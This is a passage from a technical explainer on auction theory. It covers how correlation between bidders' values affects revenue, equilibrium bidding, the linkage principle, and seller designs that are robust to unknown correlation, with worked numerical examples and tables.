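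If each bidder's own bid distribution stays the same, the average highest bid under any form of dependence is at most 1/(1 − 1/e), or about 1.58, times its average under independence. To see why, suppose the bidders' chances of bidding above an amount t add up to s. Under any joint distribution, the chance that somebody bids above t is at most min(s, 1). With independent bids it is at least 1 − e^(−s), because a bidder who exceeds t with probability q stays at or below it with probability 1 − q, which is at most e^(−q). Since 1 − e^(−s) is concave, it is at least (1 − 1/e) · min(s, 1). Independence therefore gives at least 63.2% of the highest possible chance at every t, and adding up over t gives the same bound for the average highest bid. With n bidders, the ratio is at most 1/(1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ), which is 1.33 for two bidders and 1.54 for ten. The welfare guarantee for first-price auctions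 with correlated values has the same constant, 1 − 1/e, but a different proof.

No such constant limits how far independence can overstate the figure. With ten bidders, independence overstates the comonotone figure by a factor of 6.5, and the factor grows in proportion to n. It gets closer to n as high values become rarer. If each of the ten bidders has the high value with probability 0.01, the factor is 9.6.

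The limit of 1.58 does not apply to revenue in a second-price auction. Agrawal and colleagues prove it for quantities that are submodular and never fall when a bidder joins. Submodular means that each extra bidder adds less when more bidders are already present. The highest bid qualifies, since a bid of 1 raises it by 1 if there are no other bids and by nothing if someone has already bid 1. The second-highest bid does not, because the first bid of 1 leaves it at 0 and the next raises it to 1. Suppose two bidders each bid 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise bid 0. The second-highest bid averages 0.0001 if their bids are independent and 0.01, a hundred times as much, if they are comonotone.

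Agrawal and colleagues give a more extreme example from network planning. Each of n customers places an order with probability 1/2. The planner builds capacity for all but one customer, and emergency capacity for the last costs 2ⁿ. If the orders are independent, all n arrive together with probability 1/2ⁿ, so emergencies add 1 to the average cost, compared with 2ⁿ⁻¹ if the customers always order together.

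The correlation gap can be useful even when bidders' values are independent. Yan (2018), in *Mechanism Design via Correlation Gap*, applies it to a seller who offers take-it-or-leave-it prices to bidders one at a time instead of running Myerson's optimal auction. In a single-item auction at most one bidder wins, so whether one bidder wins depends strongly on whether the others do. The seller sets each price so that the bidder would accept it with the same probability as it would have won the auction. These acceptances are independent, so the correlation gap bounds the revenue lost by using posted prices.

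In the example with two uniform values, the optimal auction has a reserve of 1/2, and each bidder wins with probability 3/8. A bidder accepts a posted price of 5/8 with the same probability, 3/8. At least one of the two accepts with probability 1 − (5/8)² = 0.609, so posted prices raise 0.381, or 91% of the optimal auction's 0.417. The guarantee is only 63% for one item, but it rises with the number of identical items and reaches 87% with ten.

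### Bids that are independent in pairs

Comparing bidders two at a time can miss dependence, because bids can be independent in every pair and still be dependent as a group. Suppose three bidders each bid 0 or 1, and four outcomes are equally likely: only bidder 1 bids 1, only bidder 2 does, only bidder 3 does, or all three do. Each bidder bids 1 half the time, and any two both bid 1 a quarter of the time, exactly as independent bidders would. But at least one bidder always bids 1, while three independent bidders would all bid 0 one time in eight. The second-highest bid averages 1/4, compared with 1/2 under independence. If every 0 becomes a 1 and every 1 becomes a 0, the highest and second-highest bids both average 3/4.

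For bids of 0 or 1, *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (Ramachandra and Natarajan, 2020) gives the highest possible chance that at least one bid is 1 when every pair of bids is independent. This maximum is the sum of the bidders' chances of bidding 1, minus the largest of these chances times the sum of the others, capped at 1. For ten bidders who each bid 1 with probability 0.1, it is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91. The table compares the pattern that reaches 0.91 with four others.

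| Pattern of bids of 1 among ten bidders | Average highest bid | Average second-highest bid |
|---|---|---|
| Always exactly one | 1 | 0 |
| One 90% of the time, all ten 1%, none 9% (pairs independent) | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| Fully independent | 0.651 | 0.264 |
| Two 45% of the time, one 10%, none 45% (pairs independent) | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Comonotone | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In each pattern, the bidders who bid 1 are chosen at random. Among all patterns in which every pair of bids is independent, the two marked as pairwise independent give the lowest and highest revenue in both columns. So if evidence shows that every pair is independent, revenue is at least 0.55 in a first-price auction but could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.45 in a second-price auction.

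Ramachandra and Natarajan also showed that for a single item with bids of 0 or 1, the best case under any dependence is at most 4/3 of the best case under pairwise independence. They later conjectured that the same limit holds for every submodular quantity that never falls when a bidder joins. They disproved this in *Counterexample to a conjecture on the pairwise independent correlation gap using AI* (2026), with an example that GPT-5.5 Pro found in 12 minutes. The example amounts to a sale of four items, A to D, where the seller wants at least one interested buyer for each. There are five possible buyers. One wants all four items, one wants A and C, and one wants B and D, and each of these three turns up with probability 0.35. The other two, one wanting A and B and the other C and D, each turn up with probability 0.3.

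If the first and third buyers always come together, the fourth and fifth always come together, the second comes alone, and the three groups never overlap, all four items always have a buyer. Under pairwise independence, at most 2.994 of the four have a buyer on average, so this correlation raises the number by a factor of at least 1.336. Under full independence, the average is 2.817.

Ramachandra (2026), in *Dimension Dependent Correlation Gap Bounds under Restricted Independence*, then proved that the limit of 4/3 holds for four bidders, and that the worst case rises to e/(e − 1) as the number of bidders grows. In a large sale of several items, pairwise independence can therefore reduce the best case by about 37%, as much as full independence can. A reduction that large remains possible even if every group of three, four or any other fixed number of bidders is independent. For one item with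 bids of 0 or 1, pairwise independence reduces the best case by at most a quarter.

### Bidders who do not react

All these comparisons keep each bidder's own bid distribution the same while the joint distribution changes. This is realistic in a second-price auction with private values, because bidding one's value remains optimal when values are correlated. The second-price figures are therefore the revenue a seller would earn if values were correlated in these ways and bidders bid their values.

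Bidders in a first-price auction have reason to adjust to dependence between their bids. A bidder who realised that its rival always bid the same amount as it did would bid slightly more, unless something such as a shared signal made matching bids worthwhile. A bidder who knew that its rival bid low whenever the bidder's own value was high would bid much less. Either change would alter the marginal distributions. The first-price figures therefore measure the error in estimating revenue from a given set of bids. The fall from 1/3 to 1/4 is not evidence that correlated values make first-price auctions less profitable.

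## How bidders respond when their private values are correlated

In a second-price auction, a bidder who learns that its rivals' values are correlated with its own has no reason to change its bid. In a first-price auction, the correlation changes what each bidder expects its rivals to bid, so its own best bid changes too. For the kind of dependence that economists study most, this change in bids can more than offset the revenue the seller loses from the correlation.

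### Affiliation

Milgrom and Weber (1982), in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, brought affiliation into auction theory from statistics. Let f be the joint density of two bidders' values. The values are affiliated if, for any two levels of the first bidder's value and any two levels of the second's,

f(high, high) × f(low, low) ≥ f(high, low) × f(low, high).

Two bidders' values are affiliated if, for any two levels of the rival's value, the odds that the rival is at the higher level rather than the lower one never fall as the bidder's own value rises. In Myerson's correlated table of 10s and 100s, the odds that the rival has 100 are 1 to 2 for a bidder with 10 and 2 to 1 for a bidder with 100. Independent values also count as affiliated, because the odds stay the same whatever the bidder's own value. With more than two bidders, the condition applies to any two lists that give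 one value per bidder. Taking the larger of each bidder's two values gives one new list, and taking the smaller gives another. The product of the joint densities at the new lists must be at least as large as the product at the original lists.

Suppose two collectors bid for a painting. Fashion adds the same amount T to both values, and each collector's own taste adds a separate amount, S₁ or S₂. Their values are X₁ = S₁ + T and X₂ = S₂ + T, where S₁, S₂ and T are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The correlation between the values is 0.5. Each collector knows their own total but not how much of it comes from fashion. De Castro (2009), in *Affiliation and Dependence in Economic Models*, notes that values made of a common part plus independent noise are affiliated if the logarithm of the noise's density is concave, which is true of uniform noise such as S₁ and S₂.

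### The first-price condition

Let G(y|x) be the probability that the highest rival value is at most y, given that the bidder's own value is x, and let g(y|x) be the corresponding density. Suppose every rival uses the same increasing bidding rule b. A bidder with value x can bid as if its value were z, in which case it wins when all its rivals' values are below z. Its expected profit is

(x − b(z)) × G(z|x).

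In equilibrium the best choice of z must be x itself. Setting the derivative with respect to z to zero at z = x gives

b′(x) = (x − b(x)) × g(x|x)/G(x|x).

The bidder with the lowest possible value bids that value, which fixes the starting point of the bid function. With independent values, G(z|x) is the same for every x, and a bidder with value x bids the average of the highest rival value, given that the rival value is below x.

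The first-order condition compares only neighbouring bids, so a much higher or lower bid might still earn more than the solution. Milgrom and Weber rule this out for affiliated values with symmetric bidders. Affiliation implies that g(z|x)/G(z|x) never falls as x rises. Suppose a bidder whose value is above z considers bidding b(z), the solution for a bidder with value z. Bidding slightly more would raise its chance of winning by at least as large a proportion as it would for a bidder with value z, and it would earn more if it won. It should therefore bid more than b(z), and by the same reasoning a bidder whose value is below z should bid less.

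If one of the two collectors has a value x of at most 1, that collector knows that T is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and x, so x − T averages x/2. If x is above 1, T is equally likely to be anywhere between x − 1 and 1, and x − T again averages x/2. The rival's value is below x if S₂ is below x − T, which happens with probability x − T, so G(x|x) = x/2 for every x. Since x − T is always between 0 and 1, where S₂ has density 1, g(x|x) = 1. The condition becomes b′ = 2(x − b)/x, and its solution is b = 2x/3, because both sides then equal 2/3.

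The higher of the two values averages 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6, so first-price revenue is 2/3 of that, or 7/9 (0.778). The lower value averages 1/2 + 1/3, so second-price revenue is 5/6 (0.833). Revenue would be lower if the values were independent and each collector's own distribution stayed the same. The density of that distribution rises in a straight line as the value goes from 0 to 1, then falls back to zero at 2. If F is the chance that one value is at most t, the lower of two independent values exceeds t with probability (1 − F)². Integrating this over t gives 43/60 from the range below 1 and 3/60 from the range above it, so second-price revenue is 46/60 = 23/30 (0.767). First-price revenue is the same by revenue equivalence.

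| Collector's value | First-price bid, independent values | First-price bid, correlated values | Average second-price payment on winning, correlated values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 1.5 | 0.905 | 1.000 | 1.111 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 1.333 | 1.500 |

Correlation doesn't change how a collector bids if their value is at most 1. Such a value puts an upper limit on T, which makes strong rivals less likely but gives no information about how weak a losing rival will be. But a value of 1.5 means that T is at least 0.5, so the rival's value is also at least 0.5. With the weakest rivals ruled out, the collector has to bid more.

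Correlation affects first-price revenue in two ways. If the collectors kept the bids in the second column, revenue would fall from 0.767 to 0.729, because the higher of two values is lower on average when they are correlated. Once the collectors adjust their bids, revenue rises to 0.778.

Under other distributions, correlation can make some bidders less aggressive. If two values are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, the ratio g(x|x)/G(x|x), measured per standard deviation, is 0.54 for a bidder one standard deviation above average, compared with 0.29 under independence. For a bidder two standard deviations below average, it is 1.9, compared with 2.4 under independence, so bids rise more slowly with value at the low end. Kadan (2004), in *Equilibrium in the Two Player, k-Double Auction with Affiliated Private Values*, found that when a buyer and a seller both name prices, correlation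 can likewise make either of them more or less aggressive, depending on their value and the strength of the correlation.

### Identical values

Suppose the collectors' private tastes matter less, so that X₁ = aS₁ + T and X₂ = aS₂ + T for some small a. For most values, G(x|x) is still 1/2, but g(x|x) is now 1/a, because the rival's value lies in a narrow range around the bidder's own. Under the first-price condition, the bid then settles at x − a/2. With a = 0.1, a collector bids about 0.05 below its value. Revenue is about 0.52 in the first-price auction and 0.53 in the second-price auction.

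As a shrinks to zero, the two values become identical, and competition pushes the bids up to the shared value, as it did for the pair in Syrgkanis's three-bidder auction. If both bidders in the baseline example always have the same value and both know it, revenue is 1/2 in both formats. If they still bid half their values, revenue would be only 1/4. An analyst who sees perfectly correlated bids therefore can't tell whether revenue is higher or lower than it would be under independence without knowing why the bids match.

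Competition removes the profit here because neither bidder has private information. Milgrom and Weber describe a similar result for first-price auctions with a pure common value. If two bidders have the same estimate and a third has a less informative but independent one, the first two earn nothing, while the third may earn a profit.

### The linkage principle

Milgrom and Weber proved that when values are affiliated and bidders are symmetric and risk-neutral, the English auction earns at least as much on average as the second-price auction, which earns at least as much as the first-price auction. The linkage principle explains this ranking by how closely the price in each auction depends on information other than the winner's own bid.

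In a first-price auction, the winner's payment depends only on its own bid. In a second-price auction, it depends on the strongest rival's value, and under affiliation a bidder with a higher value expects that rival to be stronger too. Suppose a bidder with value x bids as if its value were z. In both formats, the bidder must do best by choosing z = x. This condition determines how fast the winner's expected payment rises with z, and the rate is the same in both formats wherever the two payments are equal. The second-price payment also rises with x when z is fixed, because a higher x means stronger losing rivals. So as the bidder's value increases, the second-price payment rises at least as fast as the first-price payment wherever the two are equal. They are equal for the lowest-value bidder, so the second-price payment is never lower.

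The last two columns of the table show the difference for the collectors. A winner with a value of 1.5 pays 1.00 in the first-price auction and 1.11 on average in the second-price auction. Averaged over all values, the winner's profit is 0.389 in the first-price auction and 0.333 in the second-price auction, compared with 0.467 in either format when values are independent. A seller who designs its own rules can tie payments to rivals' information more tightly than the standard formats do.

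The seller can also link the price in a first-price auction to outside information by publishing that information. If the seller announced T before the sale, each collector would know that the other's value was uniformly distributed between T and T + 1, and would bid T + S/2. First-price revenue would rise from 7/9 to 5/6, the same as in the second-price auction. Milgrom and Weber proved that, under the same assumptions, always publishing what the seller knows never lowers the average price, and that no policy of partial or selective reporting yields a higher one.

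The English auction earns more than the second-price auction only if there are at least three bidders and they are unsure what the item is worth to them. Bidders who drop out early reveal something about the item to those who remain, who worry less about overpaying and bid higher. Milgrom and Weber suggested that their revenue ranking might explain why, by one estimate, at least 75% of the world's auctions are ascending. De Castro thinks the prevalence of ascending auctions is weak evidence for affiliation. Open auctions were the practical choice when few people could write, and if the formats earn the same, sellers have had no reason to switch.

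The ranking also allows ties. In another of Milgrom and Weber's examples, two bidders' values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1 in half of all sales, and between 1 and 2 in the rest. The values are affiliated, but each bidder can tell from its own value which kind of sale it is in. First-price bids jump from 1/2 to 1 as the value passes 1, and both formats earn 5/6 on average. If the values were independent with the same marginals, both would earn 2/3. Like the florists who know the date, these bidders face rivals whose values are independent given what they know.

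De Castro proved that for any dependent values there is some variable that would make them independent if the bidders knew it. In the collectors' case, that variable is T. But the values may then have different distributions for different bidders, and revenue equivalence would still fail. It is hard to tell from field data whether bidders know the variable, and de Castro suggests laboratory experiments, where the researcher controls what each bidder knows.

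### Where the ranking fails

**Weaker forms of positive dependence.** Milgrom and Weber introduced affiliation with the intuition that a high value for one bidder makes high values for the others more likely. De Castro points out that many weaker conditions also fit this description. He lists seven conditions, from positive correlation up to affiliation, each of which implies the ones before it. The revenue ranking survives if the ratio g(y|x)/G(y|x) rises with x, which is slightly weaker than affiliation. The ranking can fail under the next weaker condition, first-order stochastic dominance, which requires only that the chance of a rival value below any given level never rises as the bidder's own value rises.

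To see what goes wrong, suppose that each value falls in a low, middle or high range, and that 100 sales divide as follows.

| | Rival low | Rival middle | Rival high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Own value low** | 40 | 5 | 8 |
| **Own value middle** | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| **Own value high** | 8 | 3 | 20 |

A bidder with a higher value faces a stronger rival in the sense of stochastic dominance. As the bidder's value rises from low to middle to high, the chance that the rival's value is low falls from 75% to 31% to 26%, and the chance that it is low or middle falls from 85% to 81% to 35%. But among rivals whose values are not high, 8 out of 13 have middle values if the bidder's own value is middle, and only 3 out of 11 do if it is high. A bidder with a high value therefore faces stronger rivals overall than one with a middle value, but the rivals it beats are weaker, and they set the price in a second-price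 auction.

The first-price auction can also lack a symmetric equilibrium with increasing bids. Let the ranges be 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 3, with values uniform within each range. Under the first-price condition, a bidder with a value just above 2 bids 1.12 and earns 0.31 on average. The same bidder would earn 0.39 by bidding 0.5, which is enough to beat every rival in the lowest range, so the only candidate for such an equilibrium fails. De Castro proved that stochastic dominance doesn't guarantee that one exists, and that even when one does, the first-price auction can earn more than the second-price auction.

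He also reports that the first-price auction typically ranks ahead across a broad class of joint distributions, even when he considers only positive dependence. What counts as typical depends on how he weights the distributions. *Grid Distributions to study single object auctions* (de Castro, 2008) approximates a joint density by dividing the plane of values into small squares, and gives all such grids equal weight. There is no particular reason to expect real auctions to be spread evenly over these grids. The result therefore weakens the case for assuming the Milgrom and Weber ranking, but it isn't evidence for the opposite one.

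Affiliation can also fail when a value depends on several factors. Bidders' estimates of an oil field's size may be affiliated, and so may their estimates of the oil's quality, but the resulting values may not be affiliated.

**Asymmetric bidders.** When bidders are asymmetric, the first-price auction can earn more than the second-price auction even if values are independent, as in Vickrey's example of a bidder whose value everyone knows. A small amount of affiliation does not close that gap, so there is no general revenue ranking for asymmetric bidders. De Castro cites work by Philip Reny and Shmuel Zamir showing that the standard condition used to prove there is an equilibrium in which bids rise with bidders' information can fail when asymmetric bidders have affiliated information, although a weaker condition still works if each bidder's information is a single number.

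*On The Failure of the Linkage Principle in Multi-Unit Auctions* (Perry and Reny, 1997) shows that the linkage principle can fail in a Vickrey auction with only two bidders and two units. The Vickrey auction extends the second-price auction to several units.

**Risk aversion.** Risk-averse bidders bid more in a first-price auction, which works against the linkage effect. In the collectors' example, a little risk aversion is enough to reverse the ranking. Suppose a collector's satisfaction from a profit is the profit raised to the power 1 − c, where c = 0 means no risk aversion. The first-price condition then has (1 − c)G in place of G, and the bid becomes 2x/(3 − c). Both formats earn 5/6 at c = 0.2. At c = 0.5, where satisfaction is the square root of profit, collectors bid 0.8x and the first-price auction earns 0.933, compared with 0.833 for the second-price auction. Milgrom and Weber concluded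 that neither format always earns more when values are affiliated and bidders are risk-averse. They still found that the English auction earns at least as much as the second-price auction if each bidder's aversion to a given gamble does not depend on the bidder's wealth.

### Computing the equilibrium

The collectors' bids are easy to calculate because the bidders are symmetric and their values are affiliated, so a single differential equation describes everyone's bid. When the equation has no neat formula as its solution, researchers can solve it numerically. *Open vs. Sealed* (2026) does this to compare auction formats for selling the right to profit from the order of transactions on a blockchain. The second-price auction requires no equation, since the price is the second-highest of the drawn values. The all-pay auction is harder because its equilibrium has no general formula under affiliation.

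Without affiliation, a bidder may bid less when its value is higher. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues give an example with two bidders whose values are equally likely to be (0, 1), (1/2, 1/2) or (1, 0), and who must bid in multiples of 0.1. A bidder with value 1 knows that its rival has value 0 and wins with a bid of 0.1. A bidder with value 1/2 knows that its rival also has 1/2, and competition raises both bids to about 0.4. Methods that describe a bidding rule by the values at which the bid steps up fail in such cases, as does the differential equation, because both assume that bids increase with values.

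The proof that the general problem is NP-hard relies on correlation between bidders' values. It builds an auction that encodes a logical formula, in which bids represent true and false and small groups of bidders act as the formula's operators. For each operator, there are combinations of values in which only its own bidders have positive values, so no other bidders interfere. This would be impossible with independent values, because every group of bidders would sometimes have positive values at the same time as every other group. The auction has an equilibrium without randomised bids exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula.

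*On the Complexity of Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions* (2021) found that computing an equilibrium is also hard when each bidder has its own beliefs about the others' values. The problem is PPAD-complete, which roughly means that an equilibrium always exists but nobody knows a fast general way to find it. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues point out that if such beliefs could all come from one shared joint distribution, the model is the same as one with correlated values.

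Affiliation makes the problem more manageable. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues proved that when values are affiliated, there is always an equilibrium in which higher values never lead to lower bids, provided bidders may randomise when values come from a finite list. To approximate one, they either solve a smaller problem that keeps only a small subset of the allowed bids, or treat every bid as allowed. In the symmetric case, the second method lets them use Milgrom and Weber's formula and round the resulting bids to permitted ones. The rounding adds little error if the permitted bids are close together relative to the number of bidders.

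For two symmetric bidders, De Castro's grids allow an exact test of whether an increasing equilibrium exists. When the density is constant on each square of a k-by-k grid, the first-price condition gives only one candidate, and fewer than 3(k² + k) comparisons (330 for a 10-by-10 grid) are enough to determine whether either bidder would gain by departing from it. De Castro also showed that the share of grids with such an equilibrium approaches zero as the grid becomes finer. As with the revenue ranking, this share counts all grids equally, including those with jagged or negative dependence that may never occur in practice.

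Other methods do not use the differential equation. Heymann and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *A heuristic for estimating Nash equilibria in first-price auctions with correlated values*, treat each possible value of each bidder as a separate agent. In every round, each agent finds its best bid against the mixture of bids that the others have used so far, and adds that bid to its own mixture with a small weight. Correlation affects only which agents meet and how often. In one test, the values were 1/3 and 2/3 in half the sales and 2/3 and 1 in the other half. After a million rounds, no agent could gain more than 0.00015 by changing its bid. In ten randomly generated auctions, each with ten agents and 20 possible pairings, the largest possible gain ranged from about 0.0005 to 0.014, for values between 0 and 1. Heymann and Mertikopoulos do not prove that the method converges, and the procedure that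 inspired it is known to cycle in some games. But anyone can check a result by calculating how much each agent could gain by changing its bid.

An older approach limits the bidding rules instead. Vorobeychik (2012), in *Simulation-Based Game Theoretic Analysis of Keyword Auctions with Low-Dimensional Bidding Strategies*, considered only bids of the form αv or αv − βv², where v is the bidder's value. The program repeatedly searches for each bidder's best α and β against the others, estimating profits from 1,000 simulated auctions at a time, and keeps the combinations from which no bidder could gain much by changing. Drawing correlated values is as easy as drawing independent ones. But the search can't find a profitable bid outside the chosen family, and whether this matters depends on the distribution of values. The collectors' equilibrium bid with correlated values, 2x/3, has the form αv,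 but their equilibrium with independent values doesn't, because the bids flatten out above a value of 1.

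## What a seller loses by designing for independent bidders

Most advice to sellers on auction design starts from Myerson's optimal auction. When bidders' values are independent and the seller knows each marginal distribution, no other auction earns more on average. A seller can estimate the marginals well from each bidder's history alone and still be wrong about independence. The mistake may cost a few per cent of revenue or nearly all of it, depending largely on whether the bidders are alike.

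### Myerson's optimal auction

Each bidder reports its value, and the seller converts the report into a virtual value. The bidder with the highest virtual value wins, unless all of them are negative, in which case the seller keeps the item. The winner pays the lowest value it could have reported and still won. For a bidder whose value has distribution F and density f, the virtual value is

φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v).

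The subtraction in φ(v) follows from the rule behind revenue equivalence, that a bidder's expected profit grows with its value at a rate equal to its chance of winning. Suppose the seller raises the chance of winning by a small amount δ for values between v and v + dv. A bidder in that range will pay about vδ for the higher chance. But a bidder with any higher value earns δ × dv more profit, which reduces the seller's revenue by the same amount. The bidder's value falls in the range with probability f(v) × dv and above it with probability 1 − F(v). The seller's expected net gain is therefore δ × dv × (v f(v) − (1 − F(v))). Dividing this by the added probability of a sale, δ × f(v) × dv, gives φ(v).

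For a value that is uniform between 0 and 1, the virtual value is φ(v) = 2v − 1, which is negative below 1/2. If all bidders' values have this distribution, the bidder with the highest value also has the highest virtual value, so the optimal auction is a second-price auction with a reserve of 1/2, whatever the number of bidders.

When bidders' values have different distributions, the optimal auction can give the item to the bidder who values it less. In the example of Alice and Bob, her value is uniform between 0 and 1 and his is uniform between 0 and 2, so Bob's virtual value is 2v − 2. If Alice's value is 0.8 and Bob's is 1.2, their virtual values are 0.6 and 0.4, so Alice wins and pays 0.7, the value at which she would have tied. Bob's lower virtual value also makes him pay more when he wins. The optimal auction earns 0.646 on average, compared with 0.417 for a second-price auction without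 a reserve.

When a bidder's report decides whether it wins but not what it pays, as in a second-price auction, honest reporting is best whatever the others do, even if values are correlated. In such an auction, a seller who wrongly assumes independence still receives honest reports, and loses money only by picking the wrong winner or the wrong price.

The derivation assumes independence both in the rule about profit, as revenue equivalence does, and in using the same F and f whatever the other bidders report. For auctions in which honest reporting is always best, Zhang adapts the formula by holding the rivals' values fixed, so that F and f describe the bidder's value given theirs. The virtual value and the right reserve then depend on the other bidders' reports. A seller who knew the joint distribution could use this dependence to earn more, in theory almost the whole surplus.

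### How correlation changes the best reserve

Even in a second-price auction with one fixed reserve, the seller needs to know how bidders' values are correlated to choose the best reserve. *Robustly Optimal Reserve Price* (He and Li, 2019) compares two extremes for two bidders with values uniform on [0, 1]. If the values are always equal, the winner already pays their full value, so a reserve can only lose sales. If the values are perfectly negatively correlated, the higher one is never below 1/2, so a reserve of 1/2 loses no sales and raises the price almost every time.

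For a case in between, suppose the two values are identical with probability ρ and independent otherwise. Each is still uniform between 0 and 1, and their correlation is ρ. With a reserve of r, revenue averages (1 − r²)/2 when the values are identical and 1/3 + r² − 4r³/3 when they are independent. Weighting the two by ρ and 1 − ρ and setting the derivative to zero gives

r = 1/2 − ρ/(4(1 − ρ)),

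until this reaches zero at ρ = 2/3. Beyond that point the best reserve is no reserve.

| Correlation | Best reserve | Revenue at best reserve | Revenue at reserve 1/2 | Revenue with no reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.333 |
| 0.25 | 0.417 | 0.411 | 0.406 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.417 |
| 0.667 | 0 | 0.444 | 0.389 | 0.444 |

A reserve of 1/2 helps the seller when exactly one value is above it and loses the sale when both are below. If the values are independent, the first event has probability 1/2 and the second 1/4. At a correlation of 0.5, the probabilities are 1/4 and 3/8, so Myerson's reserve earns less than no reserve. But the losses are modest, at most an eighth of revenue in the table.

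### Independence in pairs and in threes

A seller who checks for correlation by comparing bidders two at a time can miss dependence, because pairwise independence does not imply full independence. The three bidders who each bid 0 or 1 are an example. Checking bidders three at a time can miss dependence too. Suppose someone tosses three fair coins and places a fourth so that the number of heads among all four is even. Any three of the coins are independent, but the first three determine the fourth.

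Gravin and Wang (2024), in *On Robustness to k-wise Independence of Optimal Bayesian Mechanisms*, imagine an advertising platform with enough data to learn every bidder's value distribution and the covariance of every pair. Even if the covariances fit independence perfectly, the platform can confirm only pairwise independence. With ten bidders who each have two possible values, the joint distribution has 1,023 free parameters. The marginals fix ten of them and the pairwise covariances fix 45 more, which leaves 968 undetermined.

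### When a small bidder displaces a large one

Gravin and Wang built an example in which the unchecked part of the distribution costs the seller almost everything. It has 100 small buyers and one large buyer. Each small buyer's value lies between 0.01 and 1, and the chance that it is at least s is 0.01/s, so it equals 1 with probability 0.01. The large buyer's value lies between 100 and 10,000, and the chance that it is at least s is 100/s, so it equals 10,000 with probability 0.01.

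Economists call these equal-revenue distributions, because every price in the range earns the same from that buyer on average. The virtual value is zero throughout the range except at the top, where it equals the value. Gravin and Wang add a tiny amount to the large buyer's value, which lifts the buyer's virtual value just above zero and breaks ties in that buyer's favour.

Under Myerson's rules, the large buyer therefore wins unless a small buyer has a value of exactly 1 and the large buyer's value is below 10,000. In that case the seller turns away a buyer who would pay 100 and sells for 1. This makes sense under independence because, when a small buyer has value 1, the large buyer can win only by reporting 10,000, so it pays 10,000 on the rare occasions when it has that value. These payments bring in 63.4 on average. Sales to the large buyer at 100, when no small buyer has value 1, bring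 in 36.6, and the small buyers contribute 0.6, so expected revenue is 100.6.

Now keep every marginal and every pair the same, but let the values fall into the following pattern.

| Share of auctions | Large buyer's value | Small buyers with value 1 | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Below 10,000 | Exactly one | 1 |
| 0.99% | 10,000 | None | 100 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | All 100 | 10,000 |

Each small buyer has value 1 with probability 1/100, whatever the large buyer's value is, and any two small buyers both have value 1 with probability 1/10,000, as independence requires. Expected revenue is 0.99 + 0.99 + 1 = 2.98, about 1/34 of what the seller expected. With n small buyers and the other numbers scaled to match, revenue is at least n under independence but stays below 3 under the pairwise-independent pattern, so the loss grows in proportion to n. The seller could have avoided this loss by ignoring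 the small buyers and offering the large one a price of 100, which it always accepts.

Three-wise independence rules this pattern out. In the example, two small buyers never both have value 1 while the large buyer is below 10,000, but under three-wise independence that would happen about once in ten thousand auctions. Gravin and Wang proved that under three-wise independence, Myerson's auction earns at least 1/64 of its revenue under full independence, for any number of bidders and any marginals. Their proof considers pairs of bidders whose virtual values are above a threshold, chosen so that the expected number of bidders who reach it is one half. Under three-wise independence, the values of those two don't affect the distribution of any other single bidder's value, so the chance that a third bidder also passes the threshold is at most a half. When no third bidder does, the two alone determine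 the price, as they would under full independence.

The guarantee is much better when all bidders have the same distribution and it is regular, meaning that the virtual value rises with the value. If the bidders are only pairwise independent, the auction still earns at least 1/2.63, or 38%, of its revenue under full independence. The optimal auction for such bidders is a second-price auction with one reserve. Only the highest bidder can win, so a buyer who would pay 1 can't displace one who would pay 100. Second-price auctions with a common reserve also keep a constant fraction of revenue when the bidders have different regular distributions, but Gravin and Wang's bound for that case is only 1/18.07.

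### Designing for the worst correlation

A seller who trusts its estimate of each bidder's value distribution, but not any assumption about how the values are correlated, can choose the auction with the highest worst-case revenue across all joint distributions that fit those estimates. Bei, Gravin and colleagues, in *Correlation-Robust Analysis of Single Item Auction*, adapted this approach from Gabriel Carroll's work on selling several goods to one buyer. They consider only auctions in which bidders always do best by reporting their values honestly, because nobody can predict how bidders would behave in other auctions if they too were unsure of the joint distribution.

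The best such auction has no simple description, even in small numerical examples. But Bei and colleagues showed that a seller can come within a factor of 4.78 of that auction's guaranteed revenue by offering each buyer in turn a take-it-or-leave-it price. If the prices never rise from one buyer to the next, revenue is lowest when the buyers' values are comonotone, because buyers then tend to refuse together.

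Suppose two buyers have values uniform on [0, 1], and the seller offers the item to the first at 2/3 and, if refused, to the second at 1/3. The first buyer accepts with probability 1/3 and refuses with probability 2/3. The second is willing to pay 1/3 with probability 2/3, so the probability that the first refuses and the second accepts is at least 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3. Expected revenue is therefore at least 2/9 + 1/9 = 1/3 under any correlation, and it equals 1/3 when the values are comonotone.

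He and Li solved the same problem for a second-price auction with a fixed reserve. With two bidders whose values are uniform on [0, 1], the best reserve is 1/3, which guarantees expected revenue of 1/3 however the values are correlated. In the worst case for this reserve, both values fall below it a third of the time and nothing sells. The rest of the time both are above it, and the higher one value is, the lower the other.

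Randomising the reserve can raise the guarantee, because no single pattern of values is then the worst for every reserve the seller might draw. Zhang's reserve, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, only matches the 1/3 that the best fixed reserve guarantees, but drawing it uniformly between 0 and 3/4 guarantees 3/8. Revenue is still a sum of one term per bidder, plus an extra amount when both values exceed 3/4. The average of that sum doesn't depend on how the values are correlated, and the extra amount can only increase revenue.

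| Design, two uniform values | Comonotone | Independent | Perfectly opposed | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price, no reserve | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Second-price, reserve 1/3 | 0.444 | 0.395 | 0.361 | 0.333 |
| Second-price, reserve 1/2 | 0.375 | 0.417 | 0.500 | 0.313 |
| Second-price, random reserve from 0 to 3/4 | 0.406 | 0.380 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Posted prices, 2/3 then 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.370 | 0.444 | 0.333 |

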